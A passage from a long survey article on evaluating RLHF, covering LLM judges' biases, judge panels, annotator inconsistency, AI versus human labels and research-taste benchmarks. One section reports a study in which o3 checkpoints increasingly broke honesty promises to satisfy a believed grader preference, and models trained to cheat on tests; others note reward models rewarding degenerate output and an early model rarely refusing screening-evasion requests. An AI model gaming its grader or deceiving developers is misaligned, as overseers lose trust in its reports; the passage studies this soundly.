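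Others suspect contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Training on random rewards might therefore just help Qwen recall memorised answers. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement on an uncontaminated benchmark.

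In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues disputed both accounts. They derived a limit on how much clipping can bias the updates and concluded that the bias is too small to teach the model anything. They found that clipping makes the policy's answers more predictable, but that this doesn't improve them by itself. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math can't explain. Gupta and Joshi summarise this third account as model strength, with stronger models more likely to benefit. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and the evaluation.

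In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still considered the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Contamination seems the best explanation for the size of the original gain, since Qwen could complete much of the test from memory, but it doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' results on other models.

These experiments used maths problems whose answers a program can check, and no human preferences, so they don't show that RLHF would work with random labels. However, comparing a trained model with its starting model can be misleading. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math by 29.1 points, but only 7.7 of those points depended on the rewards being correct. A researcher who hadn't tried random rewards would have credited all 29.1 points to the checker. The problem may be widespread, since of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy,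 44 used a Qwen model.

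## Comparisons that change who judges the finished models

A win rate depends on the evaluator as well as on the models being compared. Here is an invented example. A lab trains policy A on human labels and policy B on AI labels, then compares both with the same SFT model. Policy A's answers are clearly better than the SFT model's and no longer. Policy B's are slightly better and 100 tokens longer. Suppose that a judge prefers a policy's answer to the SFT model's with probability

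$$\sigma(q + w\,\ell)$$

where $q$ is the improvement in quality, $\ell$ is the extra length in hundreds of tokens, and $w$ is how much the judge likes length. Policy A has $q = 1$ and $\ell = 0$, while policy B has $q = 0.5$ and $\ell = 1$.

| | Judge who ignores length ($w = 0$) | Judge who likes length ($w = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A (human labels) | 73% | 73% |
| Policy B (AI labels) | 62% | 82% |

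Human labels win by 11 points with one judge and lose by 9 with the other. Policy B's lead over the SFT model (its win rate minus 50%) grows from 12 points to 32. Neither judge is necessarily wrong, since some people do want longer answers. But a lab that used only one judge couldn't tell how much its result depended on which judge it chose.

### People and models rank the same four policies

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to spend a limited labelling budget, had a similar result. The researchers used DPO to train four versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the preferences of invented users, each with a written profile. One version learned from the dataset's own label for every comparison. The other three got those labels for only 20% of comparisons and the model's guesses for the rest. For these three, the researchers picked the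 20% either at random, where the model was most uncertain, or with WAPA, a new method that estimates where a true label would correct the largest errors.

Thirteen people, who didn't know which policy was which, ranked the four answers to each of 96 prompts. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model ranked the same answers, and models from the Qwen and GLM families ranked those to 32 of the prompts. The table gives the average rank, where 1 is best and 4 is worst:

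| Judge | Prompts | Random 20% | Most uncertain 20% | WAPA 20% | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 2.75 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| DeepSeek | 96 | 2.42 | 2.56 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Qwen | 32 | 2.56 | 2.55 | 2.56 | 2.33 |
| GLM | 32 | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.39 |

People ranked the policy trained on randomly chosen labels last, but DeepSeek ranked it first. On the 32 shared prompts, DeepSeek ranked the policy trained on all the labels last, while Qwen and GLM ranked it first. So whether the other 80% of the labels improved the policy depends on the judge.

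Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. If every ranking were random, the gap between two policies' average ranks over 96 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.19. The 0.44 gap between random labels and all labels in people's rankings is probably real, but DeepSeek's four averages are all within 0.14 of each other. There is better evidence that DeepSeek couldn't detect the difference than that it found the opposite one. DeepSeek also picked a different winner for 42 of the 96 prompts when Ding and colleagues reversed the order of the answers.

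The human ranking isn't a reliable standard either. DeepSeek agreed with people on 54% of pairs of answers, barely more than chance. But on the 20 prompts that more than one person ranked, people agreed with each other on only 48% of pairs. This may be partly because they were judging on behalf of someone they knew only from a profile.

DeepSeek did much better at choosing between two stored answers from the original dataset, matching the dataset's preference 79% of the time. Those preferences were synthetic, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, a lab that tested its judge only on stored pairs would have been far too confident in the judge's verdicts on new answers.

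### Did DPO help or hurt?

Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PolyAlign*, found a disagreement about whether preference training had helped at all. They wanted models to answer as people would in each kind of conversation, and compared five versions of four small models:

- the model before any of this training
- ordinary SFT
- DPO
- Bucket-SFT, which gives each kind of conversation equal weight during SFT
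- HDPO, a version of DPO that also discourages answers whose length and other features are unusual for people in that kind of conversation

Four people rated each of 100 English answers per method from 1 to 5. Two language models, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.3 70B, scored the methods from 0 to 100. Averaging the judges' overall English scores across the four small models gives:

| Method | People | Qwen | Llama |
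|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.75 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| SFT | 4.50 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| DPO | 3.30 | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Bucket-SFT | 4.72 | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| HDPO | 4.81 | 64.0 | 67.9 |

People thought the DPO models were worse than the untrained ones, but Qwen scored them 13 points higher and Llama 10 points higher. People also ranked HDPO first, while Qwen and Llama both ranked ordinary SFT first.

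The people and the models used different scoring guides, which may explain some of this disagreement. The two model judges shared a guide and still disagreed. For the versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the Qwen judge scored four of the methods 2 to 5 points higher than the Llama judge did, but HDPO 19 points lower. A researcher with only the Qwen judge would have stopped using HDPO on this model.

Sai Teja and colleagues suspect that model judges give lower scores to answers that depart from a familiar assistant style, even when people find those answers natural. They didn't test this explanation, which is convenient for them because they invented HDPO. The human ratings were consistent, with a reliability of 0.83 in English and 0.79 in Chinese for a single rater's average score, where 1 is perfect agreement.

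### Style over substance

There is more direct evidence that style strongly affects model judges' preferences. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts on which a judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4's. They asked four judges for an overall preference and separate verdicts on five qualities. Across the models they tested, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

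The 0.999 is less damning than it looks. A judge that gives all its verdicts in one reply may decide which answer it likes and then credit that answer with good style. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers took the answers of the top-scoring model, changed one thing about them, and measured how much of the model's score disappeared:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
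| More repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

It's hard to defend a judge that penalises brevity almost five times as heavily as a serious error. Penalising sarcasm more heavily than an error is easier to defend, because sarcasm spoils every sentence, while an answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly useful.

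This matters for preference training because style is easy to change. Feuer and colleagues took three SFT models, trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback, and measured the results both with the Arena-Hard judge and with 19 tests that have known correct answers. The table gives the change in points:

| Data used for SFT | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
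| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, but most of the losses in world knowledge are larger than that. The Magpie model's score from the judge rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its score on world knowledge fell slightly.

When the judge and the tests disagree, the judge isn't necessarily wrong. Across eight leading models, scores from the Arena-Hard judge had a correlation of 0.81 with people's votes in Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.68 for HELM and 0.65 for LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. People apparently like good style too. An RLHF result based on a judge may therefore reflect what people would choose fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether the answers are true.

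### Correcting for length

Length is the easiest part of style to measure, so researchers correct for it most often. In the invented example, setting $\ell$ to zero lowers policy B's win rate with the judge that favors long answers from 82% to 62%, and policy A is ahead again. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction of this kind. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the prompt, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the effect of length removed. *RainbowPO* also reports that the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

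The length correction can underrate a policy that learned to be thorough. The invented example treats quality and length as separate numbers, but in a real answer the extra 100 tokens may be padding or the explanation the user needed, and a regression on length can't distinguish the two. The correction also doesn't adjust for headings, lists or a confident tone.

The impressive 0.98 hasn't held up either. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 23 models in April 2025, using the version of that ranking that adjusts for style:

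| Benchmark | Rank correlation with people's votes |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 0.882 |
| Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o as judge | 0.911 |
| IFEval (no judge) | 0.919 |

Controlling for length no longer brings AlpacaEval closer to people's votes. IFEval, in which a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions, does as well as the best judge. With only 23 models, the small differences in this table mean little, but the fall from 0.98 to 0.75 is large. The researchers think the newer, stronger models are harder to tell apart.

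Even 0.9 is only partly reassuring for RLHF research, because the 23 models range from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and almost any sensible judge can tell those two apart. Judges can misrank models that are closer together. People's votes put Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18th and Gemini 1.5 Flash 41st, but Arena-Hard scored Gemini higher, by 80.2 to 75.5. Arena-Hard's style correction fixed the order in this case, putting Claude ahead by 83.2 to 77.5, but length-controlled AlpacaEval still had Gemini ahead, by 57.0 to 46.5. Two policies trained from the same SFT model are usually more alike than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

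A judge can also rank models well overall while judging individual pairs of answers poorly. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4o gave inconsistent verdicts on 51% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 58% of the AlpacaEval ones. Judging each pair in both orders cancels most of the effect of position, but it can't remove a judge's preference for a particular style.

### When the judge is related to the label source

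A judge sometimes shares the preferences that the policy was trained on. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used one model as both critic and evaluator, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested finished models and found that judges favoured student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The bias was stronger with smaller students and on more subjective questions, and the study describes it as hard to detect.

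This could distort comparisons between human and AI labels, because a judge related to the AI labeller would tend to favour the model trained on AI labels. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having people judge the results. Feuer and colleagues' DPO experiment did not, because GPT-4 produced both UltraFeedback's labels and the benchmark's verdicts. Some of the Magpie model's 22.8-point gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

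In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the judge that labelled the training pairs also scored the finished policy. The researchers ran online DPO with several judges in this double role: DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Beaver, a reward model for safety; Skywork, a stronger general one; and GPT-5 mini. They either chose the training pairs at random or used active preference learning (APL), which selects the prompts and pairs that should teach the policy most. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B on harmless dialogue, averaged over three runs, with win rates against the SFT model:

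| Labeller and judge | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, APL | Change in accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 |
| Beaver | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 |
| Skywork | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 |

The last column covers seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Someone who used GPT-5 mini as the judge would conclude that random selection beats APL by 19 points, while someone who used Skywork or Beaver would conclude that the choice between them makes no difference. But changing the judge also changed the training labels, so each row describes different policies. To separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the labels, Oh and colleagues would have needed every judge to score every policy.

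A win rate can mean little when the judge also supplied the training labels. DeBERTa preferred the policy trained on its labels almost every time, although that policy had become worse at the standard tests. When asked what naphthalene does, one Llama model trained on DeBERTa's labels responded with a remark about whether an election was rigged. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers from a Gemma model trained on Beaver's labels were empty, yet Beaver gave it a win rate above 70%. A judge that hadn't supplied the labels would probably have detected these failures.

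### Would a panel of judges help?

Averaging several judges may reduce the effect of any one judge's biases. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the panel outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards particular models, and cost less than a seventh as much.

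How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in the average of $k$ judges then has variance

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and ten judges cut the variance to a tenth. If $\rho$ is 0.5, ten judges only cut it to 0.55 of the original, which is worse than two independent judges would do, and no number of judges can cut it below 0.5. Adding judges also doesn't correct a bias they all share, such as overrating long answers.

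High agreement between judges can't settle whether they are right, because judges with the same blind spot also agree. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for a way to tell the difference. They used 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, each scored by three people and five large language models. One criterion, task quality, had requirements that a rater could check. The other two were more subjective. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two raters:

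| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the subjective criteria, the models' judgments agreed with one another about as much as people's did, but they agreed much less with people's judgments, so the models shared a standard of quality that differed from the human one.

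To see whether a panel would fix this, Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person and used the average of the other two as the target. They then measured how closely the held-out person and panels of different sizes matched it. They report the results as angles, where the cosine of the angle is the correlation. Converted back into approximate correlations, the results are:

| Criterion | One model | Two models | Five models | Unlimited panel (extrapolated) | One person |
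|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Two models are enough to beat one person at judging task quality. On the subjective criteria, the researchers extrapolate that even an unlimited panel of such models would fall short of one person. The shortfall on hallucinations is tiny, and five models already come close. It's fair to conclude that a panel is much better than one model and can replace roughly one person on these questions, but not a group of people, whose average would be more reliable than any one member.

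Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The researchers compared 14 judges on a second dataset, which contained health advice in three languages. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different developers. The researchers didn't find that judges favoured answers from their own model family, so self-preference doesn't explain the shared errors in this dataset.

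The health dataset also asked raters to choose the better of two answers, which is closer to how researchers evaluate RLHF. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.445 and with people at only 0.128. The low agreement with people is hard to interpret because the dataset merges its human raters into one pool, so nobody can calculate how well the people agreed with each other. If the people agreed with each other at 0.15, the models would be doing about as well as could be expected.

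### Models that adapt to their judge

Changing who judges a finished model normally doesn't change its answers, but it may if the model reasons about who is judging it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied this possibility. It used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. During such a run, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intended will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

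To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed:

1. They made two copies of a checkpoint.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed those preferences.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

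A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding evaluations and trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotes, to test whether later checkpoints were simply more easily influenced by documents. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. In a separate experiment, versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to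 cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The researchers changed beliefs through fine-tuning because a model can recognise a test when it reads the grader's preference in its prompt. In one example, a model decided to follow the user's preference because it thought graders would reward it. If a finished model reasons like this, telling it that people rather than a program will judge its answers could change the answers as well as the scores. The o3 run didn't train on people's preferences, so it is not yet clear whether ordinary RLHF makes models equally attentive to their judges.

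## What human labels measure and which decisions people still make

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a human label often doesn't record what someone prefers, though experiments that compare human and AI labels usually assume it does. In PRISM, they found a person who rated the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

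Survey researchers have known about answers like these since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were barely related. They had no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a range from no signal to a strong one, with four categories:

- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no preference and answer because the task requires it. The "Hello" scores are an example.
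- **Constructed preferences** are put together on the spot from whatever stands out. One annotator gave a model's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive.
- **Measurement artifacts** come from confusion or carelessness. A reply that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and then 1 from the same person.
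- **Genuine preferences** stay stable over time, survive rewording and fit the person's other views.

Researchers can test whether an annotator's judgments are consistent by repeating a question later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, or asking about related cases. These checks compare answers from the same person, so a disagreement between two people isn't counted as an error. But they don't reveal when people understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent.

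### How inconsistent are annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, the same person's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, the figure was 36%.

The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of inconsistency. It covers seven pairs of similar prompts, and in four of them the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so different scores were reasonable. The inconsistency was still large in the three pairs with equivalent meanings, where 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

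The researchers then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, not all labels. The classification depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably care about. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but that follows almost directly from how they defined non-attitudes.

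Both datasets contain scores, whereas RLHF usually relies on choices between answers. Someone whose scores drift by 30 points from one week to the next may still choose the same answer every time. The study is therefore better evidence of instability in scores than in choices.

### When inconsistency matters for training

Non-attitudes, where labelers choose without a real preference, may be the least harmful kind of bad label. If 40% of labels were coin tosses, about half of them would match the real preference by chance, so the effect would be the same as reversing 20% of labels at random. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, DPO kept most of its gain with 20% of labels reversed. Training can therefore still work with such labels, although developers waste money when they pay for them.

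Inconsistency is more worrying when it follows a pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

That doesn't mean 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because close votes are easy to overturn. If ten people judge a prompt and split six to four, discarding five of them at random reverses the majority 26% of the time, compared with 8% for a seven-to-three split. The 18.6% would be easier to interpret next to the share of verdicts that change when the same number of people are removed at random, although random removal wouldn't explain why the average rating rose.

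The rating scale could explain part of the rise. Someone who rates every prompt 100, the score for extremely harmful, is always consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale may not be. If more people cluster at the top of the scale than at the bottom, filtering for consistency will raise the share of strict raters, even if they thought no harder about the prompts than the others.

Filtering might also remove minorities, although in the study demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. But the people removed were more permissive about harm than the people kept, so a filter could leave every demographic group equally well represented and still reduce the influence of permissive annotators. Some of them may be inconsistent because they can see both sides of a hard question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator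 who picks one answer 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

They also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting labels in this way improves a reward model. Until someone tests that, it makes sense to use the diagnostics on a small sample of repeated questions to find out which ones people can't answer consistently. Developers could then rewrite those questions before blaming the annotators.

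Stable preferences from experts can still measure the wrong thing. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. In the study, more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 language models. They also scored answers from −2 to 2, with negative scores for unsafe or misleading content. One possible reason for the finding is that a comparison records only which answer is better. A clinician should prefer an answer that scores −1 to one that scores −2, even though both are unsafe or misleading. A reward model would be trained on the same label if the answers scored 2 and 1.

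### A model trained without new labels

Some developers now train models without collecting new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon did this, starting from the pretrained version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. After SFT, the team ran six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, then a final stage they call RLHF.

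In that final stage, the policy answered 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, and the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored its answers. The researchers used HH-RLHF's own labels only to analyse the dataset. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

Tracing the materials back shows how much human work went into a pipeline with no new annotation:

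| Ingredient | Immediate source | People further back |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers for SFT | 17 public datasets, with many answers written by models | The datasets' creators and those models' developers |
| Prompts for RLHF | HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers, who wrote them while chatting with a model |
| Reward | Skywork's reward model | People who supervised part of its preference data |
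| Test prompts | Arena-Hard v2 | Visitors to Chatbot Arena |

The reward model has the most complicated history. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People supervised the quality of the labels, and language models acting as judges extended the work, under human guidance, to a scale that people couldn't manage. The human labels therefore reached Rufus-Air through at least two models, the judge and the reward model.

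Amazon commissioned no new annotation, but that is little evidence of how much the result depends on human labels. To measure this, Chang and colleagues would have needed to train a second reward model on the same pairs without the human supervision. The gains of 6 and 14 points come from the whole stage, including the reward model, the prompts and the optimiser.

The researchers made several decisions that don't appear in the preference data. They considered three public datasets of prompts, and the choice mattered a good deal. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following, so they removed examples with empty or degenerate answers. HelpSteer3 had more varied tasks, but the reward model couldn't score them reliably, and scientific reasoning got worse. The researchers also penalised long answers, because earlier stages had made answers longer without making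 them more useful. They put this stage last so that the policy would have less time to exploit a reward that is easy to game.

### What people decide at frontier laboratories

For Constitutional AI, Anthropic used about 16 principles to generate the harmlessness labels but kept human feedback for helpfulness, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The model that wrote the first answers to the harmful prompts had already been trained with RLHF. Anthropic has since published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave.

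People also make decisions when a model is tested before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests for "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability in areas including biology and cybersecurity. People have to define those levels and decide what to do when a model reaches one. Findings from outside testers can also lead OpenAI to change the model itself. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, three weeks before its release. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reports that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

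Across these pipelines, people still supply several things besides labels:

- **Principles.** People decide that harmlessness matters and what it covers. A model can draft the text, but a company has to adopt it.
- **Labelling prompts.** People write the instructions that an AI labeller follows. When Lee and colleagues varied the instructions and examples, agreement with human labels moved by only two or three points on each task, so the exact wording mattered less than having a capable labeller.
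- **Training prompts.** These determine which preferences the data can contain at all. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of RLHF datasets, found that they were mostly about knowledge and seeking information, and that justice, human rights, empathy and tolerance were among the least represented values. Perfect labels on such data would still teach a model little about justice.
- **Validation.** People choose the tests and judge what the results mean. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company states which alignment tests it built after training, and warns that finding no failures in them doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.
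- **Release.** People choose which checkpoint to ship and when. Amazon stopped the last stage of Rufus-Air at iteration 29.

### Are AI labels human labels at one remove?

If people write the principles and a model learned to read them from human text, perhaps AI labels are human labels after all. The argument has four premises:

1. People choose the standard by writing principles or a labelling prompt.
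2. The labelling model learned what the standard means from text that people wrote, and often from earlier human labels too.
3. The model applies the standard roughly as people would.
4. A judgement that applies people's standard as people would apply it counts as theirs, even if a machine makes it.

The first two premises are mostly true. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical analysis of the role of annotators, describes Constitutional AI in much the same way. People choose the principles, and the model uses its pretraining data as evidence of what the words mean and how to apply them. The first premise fits Rufus-Air less well, because its final stage used a score from someone else's reward model and had no written standard of its own.

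The third premise holds for some models and questions but not others. PaLM 2 Large matched human labels on 78% of summaries. But in *RLCD* (2023), a reward model trained on AI labels agreed with people about harmlessness less often than chance. Adding example comparisons to the labelling prompt gave 41% agreement with a 7-billion-parameter model and 57% with a 30-billion-parameter one. Both models had learned from a great deal of human writing, so such training doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Some preferences have to come from the person who holds them, as the failure to find a preference for poems about the sun illustrates.

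Agreement can also fall with each further remove. Suppose a model agrees with people on 78% of pairs and a second model agrees with the first on 78%. If their errors are independent, the second model agrees with people on

$$0.78^2 + 0.22^2 \approx 66\%$$

of pairs. In practice it may do better, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many labels, though consistent ones don't.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, and whether it holds depends on why people wanted human labels. *Three Models* distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may provide evidence about something, such as what most people find offensive. Or they may have authority, so that their choice counts because it is theirs.

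For the first two roles, a model that gives the same answers is a reasonable substitute. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to agree with them, so by the same argument those labels already expressed the researchers' judgement indirectly. A model can't substitute for people's authority, because a correct prediction of how someone would vote is not a vote. Some developers have tried to restore that authority by giving people a say in the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public help choose the principles, and a model does the labelling.

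The main objection to the fourth premise is that nobody chose what AI labels inherit from pretraining text, and nobody can be held responsible for it. A human labeller knows what the work is for and can explain a choice, object to an instruction or correct a mistake. Someone who wrote a forum post in 2009 can do none of this, and a developer usually can't trace an AI label back to any one writer. Human labellers are hardly independent either, since they follow instructions and risk losing the work if they disagree too often, but OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT could at least raise hard cases with the researchers in a chat room.

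If AI labels count as human supervision because they have human origins, then so does a simple length formula. Singhal and colleagues rewarded a model for writing answers of exactly 156 tokens, and people chose that number. If everything with a human origin counts, no experiment could show that one pipeline has less human supervision than another. It's more useful to accept that AI labels have human origins and ask who made each judgement and whether anyone could have corrected it.

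### Where people still judge better

Human judgement should matter most where no program can check the answer. In one such case, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time on 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

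Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the pair they hadn't talked to.

People initially agreed on only 53% of choices between proposals for the same question, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. The 77% agreement therefore applies to pairs where at least one person saw a clear winner, and doesn't show that researchers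 can rank ordinary proposals reliably.

The estimate for humans is also a little indirect. In many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues took the two scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but a ranking of the models below it would be very unreliable. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general progress in AI hasn't obviously carried over to this task.

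Part of the models' difficulty seems fixable. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to reward a proposal simply for answering the question that prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall accuracy of 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

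There is also no independent measure of which proposal was better, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. One commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

Models look much stronger when they can test their ideas by experiment. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of AI experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Judging ideas before testing them is harder. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed and ranked small experiments, and there was no clear evidence that running the experiment a model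 ranked first was better than running the one it wrote down first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI ideas and human papers that departed from the research community's later choices. Experts who didn't know the source of each proposal judged the AI ideas less feasible.

### Who defines the problem?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published on the same research blog in the same month as TASTE, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour on one processor, and sharing their results.

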